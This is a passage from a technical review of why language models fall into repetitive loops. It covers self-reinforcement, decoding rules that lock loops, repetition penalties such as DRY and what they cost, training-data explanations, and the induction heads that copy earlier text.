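A longer version of the game produces repetition. A gambling machine has five arms, and the best one pays out 75% of the time while each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert, who knows which arm is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that has learned these probabilities pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, to a third of what they were. But the model also treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, which multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Together the two updates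 double the odds, so the model assigns a higher probability to arm 3 being best after losing on it.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls by such a model. Arm 1 was the best, but in one run the model pulled arm 3 on every turn but one, and in another it mostly pulled arm 2. When the model treated its past pulls as interventions, all three runs settled on arm 1. The paper makes the same point about conversation with an imagined fast-food assistant. When a customer corrects its claim about the menu, the assistant agrees but soon repeats the claim, because it treats its own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu.

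If the aim is only to produce random text like the training set, the chain rule requires the model to condition on its own tokens. Pure sampling would then produce loops as often as people do. But treating those tokens as evidence of what should come next can mislead the model when something outside the text determines the right continuation, such as the correct answer to a user's question. The same problem arises when the decoding rule favors probable tokens. Greedy decoding may write a line twice because the line is likely, and the model then predicts the next tokens as if the two copies came from someone who repeats lines forever. If the model discounted its own copies in the illustration above, the chance of another would stay at 0.02%.

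More data and a larger model would not remove the problem. Ortega and colleagues argue that the error persists however well a model predicts the expert, because it comes from using predictions as actions. This error differs from exposure bias, which perfect learning would remove. They propose letting the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies the right next action. This method is much like DAgger and has the same limitation for text, where no such expert is available.

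### When escape becomes impossible

Self-reinforcement makes a loop likely, but not certain, to continue. Chen and Wang work out when it becomes certain. They start from the fact that the context is completely predictable while a loop continues, because it consists of the opening, some number of copies and part of the next one. A researcher can therefore paste in the copies and read off every probability without waiting for the model to generate a loop.

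Let Q(n) be the probability of producing one more complete copy when n are already in the context. It is the product of the probabilities with which the decoding rule picks each token of that copy. Starting from k copies, the probability that the loop lasts for at least m more is

Q(k) · Q(k + 1) · … · Q(k + m − 1)

If a loop repeats a ten-token line and the decoding rule picks each token with probability 0.99, the probability Q of repeating the whole line is 0.90, and the loop has a 13% chance of lasting another 20 copies. At 0.9999 per token, that chance is 98%. If every token has a probability of exactly 1, the loop is a locked loop and never ends.

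Pure sampling can't lock a loop at any temperature above zero, because every token keeps some probability. If Q never exceeds 0.9, the loop will last for at most nine more copies on average. But some loops could still go on forever if the chance of escape shrinks quickly enough from one copy to the next, because the infinite product then stays above zero. In Chen and Wang's measurements, the median chance of escape per copy after 200 copies ranged from 10% for Llama-3.2-3B to about one in 6,000 for Qwen3-8B. Farid's measurements implied that every loop eventually ends at any temperature above zero, but these figures don't settle the question, because most models' confidence was still rising slowly after 200 copies.

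Nucleus sampling can lock a loop by discarding every token that would end it. Suppose the threshold p is above one half. If the loop's next token has a probability q of at least p, it ranks first, because all the other tokens together have less than one half. It then fills the nucleus on its own, and that position is locked. If q is below p, the nucleus includes at least one other token, so an exit remains. The whole loop is locked when q is at least p at every position. Min-p sampling with a fraction of 0.1 locks a position when every other token has less than a tenth of the loop token's probability. Greedy decoding locks a position as soon as the loop token is the most probable one.

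Lowering the temperature before truncating makes locking easier. At a temperature of 0.7, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 locks a position once the model gives the top token a probability of about 0.82.

Chen and Wang measured how often this happens in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated English and Chinese Wikipedia sentences, lines of dialogue, list items and code up to 200 times. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of these spans were locked throughout the last ten copies, depending on the model. None was locked under pure sampling. Half of the Wikipedia sentences were locked at every position after 5 to 71 copies. Because the researchers supplied the copies, the figures describe what happens once a loop is under way, not how often one starts.

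A loop can ruin an output without being locked. When Chen and Wang asked for structured text such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B looped to the limit in 59 of 360 outputs at its recommended settings. At a temperature of 0.6 without truncation, where no loop can lock, it looped to the limit in 53. For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 54 and 40. Removing truncation thus saved only a minority of these outputs. Most of them failed because the model was nearly certain to continue the loop, and truncation turns that near-certainty into certainty. At a temperature of 1 without truncation, the counts fell to 24 for Qwen3-4B and 0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

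### Text that never stops

In an earlier paper, *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that a decoding rule can produce endless text by never selecting the token that marks the end, even when the model gives endless text a probability of zero.

Suppose a model always gives the end marker a probability of at least some ξ > 0. Under pure sampling, the chance that the text is still going after t tokens is at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero. If the end marker is also always the least probable token, any decoding rule that discards even the single least probable token at each step will discard the end marker every time, and the text will never end. Welleck and colleagues construct a network with this property, and their result covers greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and nucleus sampling. The theorem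 shows that such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that practical models behave this way.

They therefore also tested trained models. They trained the smallest GPT-2 further on Wikipedia passages and had it continue new ones by greedy decoding. It failed to stop within 500 tokens in 37.9% of cases, although the human-written passages were usually much shorter. When a simpler recurrent network was decoded greedily, 12% of its continuations ran past 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of anything in its training data, while those produced by pure sampling always ended.

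One remedy is never to discard the end marker. Another is to build the model so that the marker's probability can only rise as the text gets longer. The second remedy eliminated GPT-2's failures to stop, but raised its perplexity from 20.9 to 27.3. It also doesn't prevent repetition. One continuation about the Chinese poet Du Fu repeated "the Order of the" and "the Republic of the" many times before ending with the British Empire. Failing to stop and repeating are separate faults, although a locked loop has both, since its next token is never the end marker.

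### Penalties that run out and penalties that grow

Many programs that run language models try to prevent loops by lowering the scores of tokens that have already appeared. These repetition penalties are part of the decoding rule and do not change the model's own probabilities. Xu and colleagues instead retrain the model so that repeating a sentence makes it less probable.

A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already occurred. A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each occurrence. The multiplicative penalty divides a token's score by a constant such as 1.1 if the score is positive, and multiplies it by that constant if it is negative.

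Chen and Wang's analysis shows what a penalty has to do to open a locked loop. Subtracting d from the loop token's score lowers its log-odds, log[q / (1 − q)], by at most d when other tokens may be penalized too. The position is sure to stay locked as long as

log[q / (1 − q)] − d ≥ log[p / (1 − p)]

With p = 0.9, a penalty of 1 raises the locking threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 0.9945. A penalty with an upper limit therefore only postpones the lock. After 200 copies, the typical log-odds of a loop token ranged from 6 to 18 across the models, or probabilities from 0.998 to 0.99999998. A penalty that keeps growing will eventually exceed any fixed log-odds advantage, as long as some probability remains on tokens the text has not used.

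The table gives the range across the eleven models for loops still locked over the last ten copies. All results use nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. Most of the low figures for limited penalties come from Gemma-2-2B.

| Penalty | As the loop continues | Loops still locked |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71–100% |
| Presence | Stays the same | 19–100% |
| Frequency, last 64 tokens only | Stops growing | 15–99% |
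| Multiplicative, mild | Limited by the size of the score | 7–99% |
| Multiplicative, strong | Limited by the size of the score | 0–35% |
| Frequency, whole context | Grows steadily | 0% |
| DRY | Grows exponentially, with an exception | 0–2% |

The frequency penalty can break any loop if it counts over the whole context, but it also penalizes words that any long text needs. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) found that it failed badly on reasoning models even at low strengths. Over thousands of tokens, the penalty on common words and punctuation grew until the model could hardly use them. The model then fell into a new kind of loop, repeating one token until its penalty became too large and then switching to another. The multiplicative penalty did less harm but still left up to about 4% of responses looping at low temperatures.

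Ginart and colleagues' own penalty favours tokens that would be hard for a file-compression program to predict from the previous 512. On mathematics and science questions it removed nearly all loops, even under greedy decoding, without lowering accuracy. At the strength they used, it can shift one token's score relative to another's by only about 2.7. This upper limit means that, by Chen and Wang's criterion, it could not break a well-established loop. Its success suggests that a modest penalty may be enough if it acts before self-reinforcement has built up.

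The multiplicative penalty also depends on the zero point of the model's scores, which is arbitrary because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a token that has already occurred scores 2 and a new one scores 1. Dividing the first score by 1.3 reduces that token's probability from 73% to 63%. If the scores were 12 and 11, the original probabilities would be identical, but the same penalty would reduce the first token's probability to 15%. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) found that shifting the scores changed between 58% and 96% of greedy tokens at a strength of 1.3. At that strength, the share of outputs that were valid JSON and had the requested fields fell from 97% to 23%. JSON needs the same quotation marks, colons and brackets in every record, and the penalty makes these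 repeated tokens less likely.

### DRY and the cost of suppressing repetition

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would extend a sequence that already appears in the context. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and several popular programs for running open models now include it. Suppose the last M tokens also occur earlier in the text, and a candidate token followed them there. DRY subtracts

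λ · b^(M − a)

from the candidate's score if M is at least a. With the usual settings of λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2, a match of three tokens costs 1.4, a match of five costs 4.3 and a match of ten costs 70. Common words remain free as long as they appear in new combinations.

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, compared DRY with other penalties on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They counted how often a new token extended a match of at least four tokens. The rate was 12.4% without a penalty, 11.2% with a presence penalty, 9.7% with a frequency penalty, 8.3% with the multiplicative penalty and 6.5% with DRY. Disturbing the scores at random, equally often, left the rate at 12.1%, so DRY's effect comes from the matching itself. This measure favours DRY because it counts the event that DRY penalizes. In a blind comparison, which is more independent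 evidence, human judges preferred DRY's output for avoiding loops 48% of the time and the unpenalized output 7% of the time, with ties in the rest.

To protect formatting, DRY stops matching at certain characters, called sequence breakers, which by default are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. This creates the exception in the table. If a loop never goes more than g tokens without a breaker, the match can't exceed g − 1 tokens, so the penalty is capped. The cap is 4.3 for g = 6 and 13.1 for g = 8. Chen and Wang confirmed this by inserting colons into repeated sentences at different intervals. With a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the locked loops stayed locked under DRY. With a colon after every eight, 0.2% did. With semicolons, which are not breakers, none stayed locked.

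Breakers and loops are both most common in structured text. At recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its structured outputs and none of its prose. Chen and Wang therefore add a term that counts how many times the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, ignoring breakers, and triples the penalty with each further occurrence. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 150 loops ran to the length limit with DRY alone, and none did when the count term was added.

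DRY also penalizes useful repetition. A mathematical derivation copies expressions from one line to the next, and three matching tokens are enough to trigger the penalty. On GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, Chen and Wang measured these accuracies:

| Model and test | Recommended settings | With DRY | Change with the count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | −0.6 points |
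| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | −1.0 points |

In one case, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. In many of its other failures, it ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

Weidmann and colleagues, however, found that DRY left a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K within the normal variation between runs. That model is much larger, and the problems are easier than those in MATH-500, which may explain the difference. They also applied DRY to only the last 1,024 tokens, compared with 4,096 in Chen and Wang's tests. When Chen and Wang shortened the range to match, Qwen still scored 9.2 points below its usual result on MATH-500. Developers therefore can't assume from the Llama result that DRY is harmless for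 a small model on hard problems.

Repetition penalties do the most harm when the user wants repetition. Chen and Wang asked for a sentence copied several times, a chorus after each verse, or a fixed line in every item of a list. The models succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at recommended settings, but in only about 10% with DRY. On a stricter set of copying tasks, the count term alone recovered roughly half of what DRY had lost. It handles short requests better because it allows a couple of copies before it applies a penalty, but it doesn't distinguish a long chorus from a loop. In another test, each record of a table had to include the same note of more than 25 tokens. With DRY, neither model completed any record correctly. The later copies of the note contained extra spaces, which broke the match and avoided the penalty.

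## Repetition in the training data

Some researchers think that models loop because they learned from repetitive text. Few people write one sentence again and again, but training collections often contain a lot of repetitive text, as Mahaut and Franzon (2025) note in *Repetitions are not all alike*. Training text includes choruses and tables, the kinds of text that repetition penalties damage most.

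Developers already filter some repetitive text out of training data. *KORMo* (2025) describes a Korean reasoning model whose developers discarded web pages with too many repeated spans of eight to ten words, because such pages can teach a model to repeat. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a filter that DeepMind had designed for its Gopher model kept only 45.3% of a large collection of web text. Developers also filter repetition for other reasons. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 team removed documents that repeated a short span 32 or more times because they often coincided with sudden jumps in the training loss.

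### Words that many other words lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame human language itself. They start with a model that looks only at the previous word, which mathematicians call a Markov chain. A table of probabilities then describes the whole model, with a row for each current word and a column for each next word. The inflow of a word w is the sum of its column:

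inflow(w) = Σ P(w | v)

where the sum runs over every word v that could come before it. Inflow differs from frequency because it counts rare and common preceding words equally. A word that always follows each of a hundred rare words has an inflow of at least 100, but may itself be uncommon.

Here is a made-up language with three words:

| Current word | Next: and | Next: up | Next: down | End of text |
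|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| up | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| down | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Inflow** | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | – |

Both "up" and "down" usually lead to "and", so a text that leaves "and" usually returns to it soon. Under pure sampling, the chance of being back at "and" two words later is 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.8, or 0.72. Suppose instead that "and" leads to "up", "up" to "down" and "down" to "and", each with probability 0.8, and that each word leads to the third word with probability 0.1. Every word then has an inflow of 0.9, and the chance of being back after two words falls to 0.16.

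Fu and colleagues measure the tendency to repeat with

R = Σ tr(B²ᵏ) / mᵏ

where the sum runs over loop lengths k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. B is the table without its last column and its inflow row, m is the average number of different words that can follow a word, and tr adds up the diagonal. The diagonal of B²ᵏ gives the chance of being back at the starting word after 2k steps, which is long enough to go twice around a loop of k words. Dividing by mᵏ adjusts for the number of possible paths. R is 1.16 for the first table and 0.42 for the second. They call R the average repetition probability, although it can exceed 1.

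The link to inflow comes from an upper bound, which holds under a condition on the table that both examples meet:

R ≤ ‖B²‖* / minᵢ [ m − ½(outᵢ + inᵢ) ]

Here outᵢ and inᵢ are the row and column sums of B² for word i, and ‖·‖* is a measure of a matrix's size. A higher inflow makes the denominator smaller and so raises the bound, but a higher upper bound does not mean R is higher. The inflow in the bound also covers two steps rather than one, and it is only 0.88 for "and" in the first table.

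The theory explains greedy decoding less well. Under greedy decoding, the first table produces "and up and up" forever, and the second produces "and up down and up down" forever. A model that conditions only on the previous word must loop unless the text ends, because it always follows a given word with the same next word. Inflow can affect which loop the model enters, but not whether it enters one.

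To extend the result to ordinary language models, Fu and colleagues assume that the table at each step differs from a fixed one only by small, independent random amounts. Self-reinforcement violates this assumption, because each copy of a span shifts the probabilities in the same direction. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) also consider the bounds difficult to extend to general models.

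Fu and colleagues tried to reduce repetition by merging pairs such as "involved in" into a single token when the first word strongly predicts the second. They adjusted the temperature so that the outputs were about as predictable as human text. On Wikipedia text, the share of repeated spans was then 0.156 with merging and 0.195 with nucleus sampling. Human raters scored the two almost equally for repetition, at 3.40 and 3.38. They gave greedy text 3.34, although its share of repeated spans was 0.733, so the ratings may not have been very sensitive. The paper's example output for the new method still repeats four times, with different months, that a battalion took part in Operation Iraqi Freedom.

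### Changing the training text

To test the effect of training text, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, took equal amounts of text from five sources: Wikipedia, general web pages, legal texts, medical papers and scientific preprints. They sorted the passages from each source by rep-2, which is seq-rep-4 with two-token spans, and divided them into six parts with the same number of words. They then trained a GPT-2 model on each part and had it continue test passages by greedy decoding.

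Within every source, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and Li and colleagues call the correlation strong. However, models trained on equally repetitive text from different sources repeated themselves to different degrees. Sorting text by repetition probably also separates kinds of writing, such as lists from narrative, so the six parts may differ in other ways too.

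The output was also more than ten times as repetitive as the training text. The training text may influence how much a model repeats, but something in the learning or the decoding rule must amplify the effect.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on instructions and answers. Before this training, its output had a rep-2 of 47.8%. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions with a rep-2 of 5.5%, reduced it to 15.1%. Training on Wikipedia sentences rewritten as instructions, with a rep-2 of 10.3%, raised it to 54.1%. They suggest that low repetition in instruction data helps explain why chat models seldom loop. But the two datasets differ in much more than repetition, so this is weak evidence for that explanation. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the training examples for reasoning models, which often include backtracking and reconsideration,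 made loops common again.

In a cleaner experiment, Guan and Huang trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 20,000 examples of each of three kinds of text, then used greedy decoding to generate continuations of Wikipedia articles.

| Training text | Outputs that fell into loops |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Wikipedia passages | 60.42% |
| 30 random Wikipedia sentences per example | 96.04% |
| 30 random sentences, with at most one token shared among any five in a row | 1.67% |

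The last two rows give the best comparison, because both kinds of text consist of unrelated sentences and differ mainly in how often words recur. Removing almost all nearby repetition nearly eliminated the loops and removed the self-reinforcement that both other models showed. Pipis and colleagues' path-finding experiment showed that a few looping examples can produce self-reinforcement, but the random sentences rarely, if ever, contained a loop to imitate, which suggests that ordinary repetition of common words is enough to produce it.

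These results strongly support the training-text explanation, but nobody could train a useful model on the third kind of text, because ordinary writing has to repeat some words, such as "lobster" in an article about a lobster.

### Hiding repeated words during training

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the influence of repetition without changing the text, with a method they call repetition dropout. A Transformer uses attention to take information from earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Whenever a two-token span occurred more than once in a passage, they hid all its occurrences from attention with a probability of 0.6, making a separate random choice for each layer. The model still had to predict the repeated words, but it often couldn't look back at the earlier copies. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

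The table gives the rep-2 of greedy output, with the model's perplexity on human text in brackets. The legal and web results come from the conference version of Li and colleagues' paper.

| Training | Wikipedia | Legal texts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.05% (21.98) | 51.74% (16.13) | 73.96% (80.37) |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33% (23.50) | 38.82% (18.85) | 63.43% (91.75) |
| Repeated tokens hidden | 9.78% (28.26) | 10.15% (20.68) | 25.24% (107.02) |
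| Human text | 3.56% | 2.77% | 4.53% |

Hiding repeated tokens worked far better than hiding random ones, so the effect doesn't come just from making training harder. All the models in a column learned from the same text, so the experiment shows that loops depend on what a model learns to do with repetition as well as on the text itself.

The method also made the models worse at predicting human text, raising perplexity on Wikipedia by 29%. To find out why models learn to repeat, Li and colleagues examined 300 passages that contained a repeated pair of words. Nearly half of the repetitions were grammatical, about a quarter were common phrases such as "pair of", and about a quarter concerned the subject of the article, such as "H. gammarus" in an article about that species of lobster. When they hid the earlier occurrence from an ordinary GPT-2, its predictions of subject words became noticeably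 worse, while its predictions of the other two kinds hardly changed. Copying therefore helps predict names and topics, so training a model to minimize its loss encourages it to copy.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives some evidence that useful copying and loops are connected. It identifies internal features in Qwen3-8B that became strongly active during endless repetition. The researchers had expected useful repetition to involve different features, but the same ones also became active when the model restated a user's question. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) relates the formation of copying circuits to how often pairs of tokens repeat in the training text.

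### Whether repetition in the text explains every remedy

Li and colleagues argue that earlier remedies work because they penalize repetition in the training text. In their view, this repetition is the common cause behind the explanations based on inflow, the likelihood objective and self-reinforcement. They tested this with two remedies, Fu and colleagues' merging of high-inflow pairs and ScaleGrad, which changes training to favour words that the text has not used yet. They applied each remedy only to repeated words, then only to random selections of the same size.

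| Remedy | Applied to | Share of training words | rep-2 of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 47.05% |
| Merging | All high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 41.91% |
| Merging | Repeated high-inflow pairs | 8.1% | 43.62% |
| Merging | Random high-inflow pairs | 8.1% | 52.41% |
| ScaleGrad | All earlier words | 100% | 12.49% |
| ScaleGrad | Repeated words | 19.0% | 17.53% |
| ScaleGrad | Random earlier words | 19.0% | 22.97% |

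The merging results support the claim, since merging only the repeated pairs produced most of the benefit and merging random pairs made the results worse. But even the full method reduced rep-2 by only five points, so the claim explains only a small improvement.

The strong form of the claim fails for ScaleGrad. Applying the method to random earlier words reduced repetition about four-fifths as much as applying it to repeated words. A simpler explanation for both results is that penalizing any earlier words discourages repetition, whether or not the training text repeats them, because choosing an earlier word always means repeating it.

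The case that the likelihood objective doesn't cause repetition is even weaker. Li and colleagues point out that their model with repetition dropout also used this objective and looped much less. But that model had a higher perplexity, so ordinary maximum-likelihood training would favour the model that loops. Li and colleagues did not run comparable tests with random words for unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, or for Xu and colleagues' method based on self-reinforcement. They also used greedy decoding throughout, so the experiments can't show that the training text matters more than the decoding rule.

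### What the training text leaves unexplained

How much a model repeats also depends on how tightly its input constrains the output. In *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, Riley and Chiang (2022) trained models to translate German and Chinese talks into English, shortening the source sentences in steps of 10% but keeping the English translations the same. Beam search and greedy decoding produced about as much repetition as the human translations when the models had the full source, but clear loops when they had only the first tenth. Random samples did not loop at any source length, so the loops appeared only with decoding methods that favor probable text.

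All the models learned to write the same English text, so its repetition rate cannot explain the difference. Riley and Chiang also rejected the idea that shorter sources cause repetition simply by making the model less certain, because label smoothing, which also makes predictions less certain, had very little effect.

How much a model repeats also depends on how long it is trained. Guan and Huang trained GPT-2 on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and tested its predictions on human-written contexts. Early in training, about 90% of its top predictions were words that had already appeared. This share fell as training continued, but it was still well above the human rate when the loss on new text stopped improving. Further training brought it closer to the human rate, but by then the model had overfitted its training passages and its writing no longer matched the prompt. Because the training text stayed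 the same throughout, this is evidence of an error in learning, in which the model learned to repeat faster than it learned when not to.

Model size also affects repetition. Li and colleagues generated text with OPT, a family of open models from Meta. Repetition dropped sharply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but only slightly beyond that size, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

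Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models instead of training new ones. Each run began with two random tokens. At each step, the program added the model's most probable next token and kept only the latest two tokens as context. Vera Zúñiga ran this from 96 starting pairs per model and counted the runs that ended up repeating a single token forever.

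One comparison covered seven models, in two groups of similar size, all trained on The Pile, a public dataset. Pythia and GPT-Neo are Transformers, while RWKV and Mamba use a running memory instead of standard attention.

| Model | Most common final token | Runs ending on that token | Runs settling on a repeating token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410M | line break | 45% | 46% |
| RWKV, 430M | time | 52% | 1% |
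| Mamba, 370M | first | 82% | 1% |
| Pythia, 160M | line break | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-Neo, 125M | side | 46% | 5% |
| RWKV, 169M | line break | 47% | 0% |
| Mamba, 130M | The | 57% | 0% |

Only Pythia regularly settled on one repeating token. Larger GPT-Neo models ended on the line break more often than Pythia-160M did, but almost never stayed there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token the runs reach, while something else about the model determines whether it repeats that token. The attention mechanism alone cannot explain the repetition, because GPT-Neo is also a Transformer.

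The census also tested inflow. In 12 of the 13 models suitable for this comparison, the most common final token was in the top tenth for inflow, but common words usually have high inflow. When Vera Zúñiga compared each final token with the 50 tokens closest in frequency, it stood out for high inflow in only one model. This contradicts Fu and colleagues' claim that inflow matters rather than frequency, at least for this kind of repetition.

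Another comparison used two versions of Pythia, one trained on The Pile and the other on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. The share of runs that settled on a repeating token was similar, at 46% for the first and 43% for the second. This is only weak evidence about the training-text explanation, because removing duplicate documents does not remove repetition within each document. The deduplicated copy was also smaller, so the second model read much of its text twice. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) likewise studies the repetition of whole documents.

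The census has serious limits, most of which Vera Zúñiga states. It compares models that differ in training schedules, tokenizers and other details, so it can't show what causes a difference between them or refute an experiment that changes the training text. Its two-token context is also far from normal use. Vera Zúñiga reports in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) that four of six models never settled on a repeating token once the context grew to 16 tokens. Placing the same nine-token passage before the context lowered the share from 43% to 2% for one Pythia model and raised it from 21% to 98% for a version of Falcon.

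There are only finitely many pairs of tokens, so every run must eventually return to an earlier pair and then cycle. GPT-Neo, RWKV and Mamba would therefore loop too if the runs continued long enough, but their loops would contain more than one token. The census shows that models trained on the same text can enter different kinds of loop, but not that they loop at different rates when generating ordinary text.

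### If the data account is right

The simplest version of the data account holds that models loop because their training text contains loops. If so, maximum-likelihood training worked as designed, and the model learned unwanted spam and boilerplate along with everything else. Better learning would only make the imitation more exact, so to reduce looping, developers would have to change the text or train for something other than imitation.

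The experiments better fit another version of the explanation, in which useful repetition teaches a model to copy, and the model then copies too much. In Li and colleagues' test, Wikipedia's own rep-2 was 3.56%, and few readers would object to a model that repeated itself that often. Their ordinary model reached 47.05% under greedy decoding. In this version, people did want the model to repeat as often as the text does, but the learning and the decoding rule together made it repeat more. Filters can remove pages of spam, but a model also learns to copy from the names and terms that any coherent article has to repeat.

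## Induction heads and other mechanisms that copy

Researchers have identified some of the parts of a Transformer that copy earlier text. The best understood is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

### How an induction head works

A Transformer processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers for every position. At first the list describes only the token there, and each layer adds information to it. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query from the current position and a key from every position so far. The more closely a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the weights add up to one. The head takes a weighted average of the information at those positions and adds the result to the current position's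 list. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into scores for the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. If the text so far is A B C A B, then C would continue the pattern.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
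| Mark added by the previous-token head | – | after A | after B | after C | after A |

In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies the identity of that token. Position 3 then contains information about both its own token, C, and the token before it, B. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 5 from the current token, B. The query matches the information at position 3 that the previous token was B, so most of the head's attention weight goes there. The head copies C, which raises C's score.

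The marks are necessary because a position holds information only about itself and earlier positions. A head that matched the current B with the earlier B would attend to position 2, which holds no information about the token that came next. This is why Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer models of the same kind.

The rule works whatever the tokens are, so researchers test for it with nonsense. They write n random tokens twice in a row and compute a prefix-matching score for each head:

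score = (1/n) Σ α(i, i − n + 1)

where the sum runs over the positions i in the second copy, and α is the weight the head gives from position i to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. A head that always attends to that token scores 1. Such heads could explain why strings of random words also became more probable when Xu and colleagues repeated them.

### Evidence from training

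Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly during a short early period, visible as a bump in the loss curve. In the same period, the models gained most of their in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th.

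Both changes could have had a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. When they altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. When they switched off the induction heads in small trained models, in-context learning fell sharply. They rate their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
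|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the evidence for the broader claim about in-context learning is mainly correlational. Yin and Steinhardt later found that models rely on a different set of heads to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Explaining loops requires only the narrower claim that induction heads copy repeated text, which is true by definition. It is still unclear how much these heads contribute to the loops that models write.

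### Why likelihood training favours copying

Copying a name can greatly reduce the loss. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, compared two small models on the opening of *Harry Potter*. When "Dursley" appeared for the second time, an ordinary two-layer model gave the name's last token, "ley", a probability of 92%. A model whose training data had damaged its ability to copy gave it 10%. The loss on that token was therefore 0.08 for the first model and 2.30 for the second.

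Copying reduces the loss only if the earlier continuation predicts the next one well. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider test this in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They generated artificial text based on how often token pairs occur on web pages, and controlled two quantities. Frequency was the share of tokens that repeated an earlier token, and reliability was the chance that the token after the repeat matched the token after the first occurrence.

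They trained 60 small models on different combinations. At a reliability of 10%, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. At a frequency of 10%, the heads formed when reliability was at least 30%, but not when it was 10% or 20%. The boundary was approximately

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

so if only 1% of tokens gave an opportunity to copy, the earlier continuation would have to recur about 89% of the time. Real web text showed the same dependence. When only 30% of the training passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

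Aoyama and colleagues could also predict when the heads would form. If each training update uses B passages of C tokens, the heads appear after about

N = 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, that is about 46 million tokens, and with 512 passages it is about 410 million. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Differences in when copying develops therefore probably don't explain why larger models loop less.

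This kind of copying can be the best way to predict the next symbol. Aoyama and colleagues describe an experiment in which Edelman and colleagues trained models on sequences made from a few symbols, and kept changing the probabilities with which one symbol followed another. The models couldn't memorize those probabilities, so the best possible prediction came from counting what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. The models learned to do this by forming induction heads.

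### Repeated documents can weaken copying

Repeating training data does not always strengthen copying. Hernandez and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens each, mostly unique text plus a small set of documents repeated many times. Performance suffered most at an intermediate number of repeats. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size.

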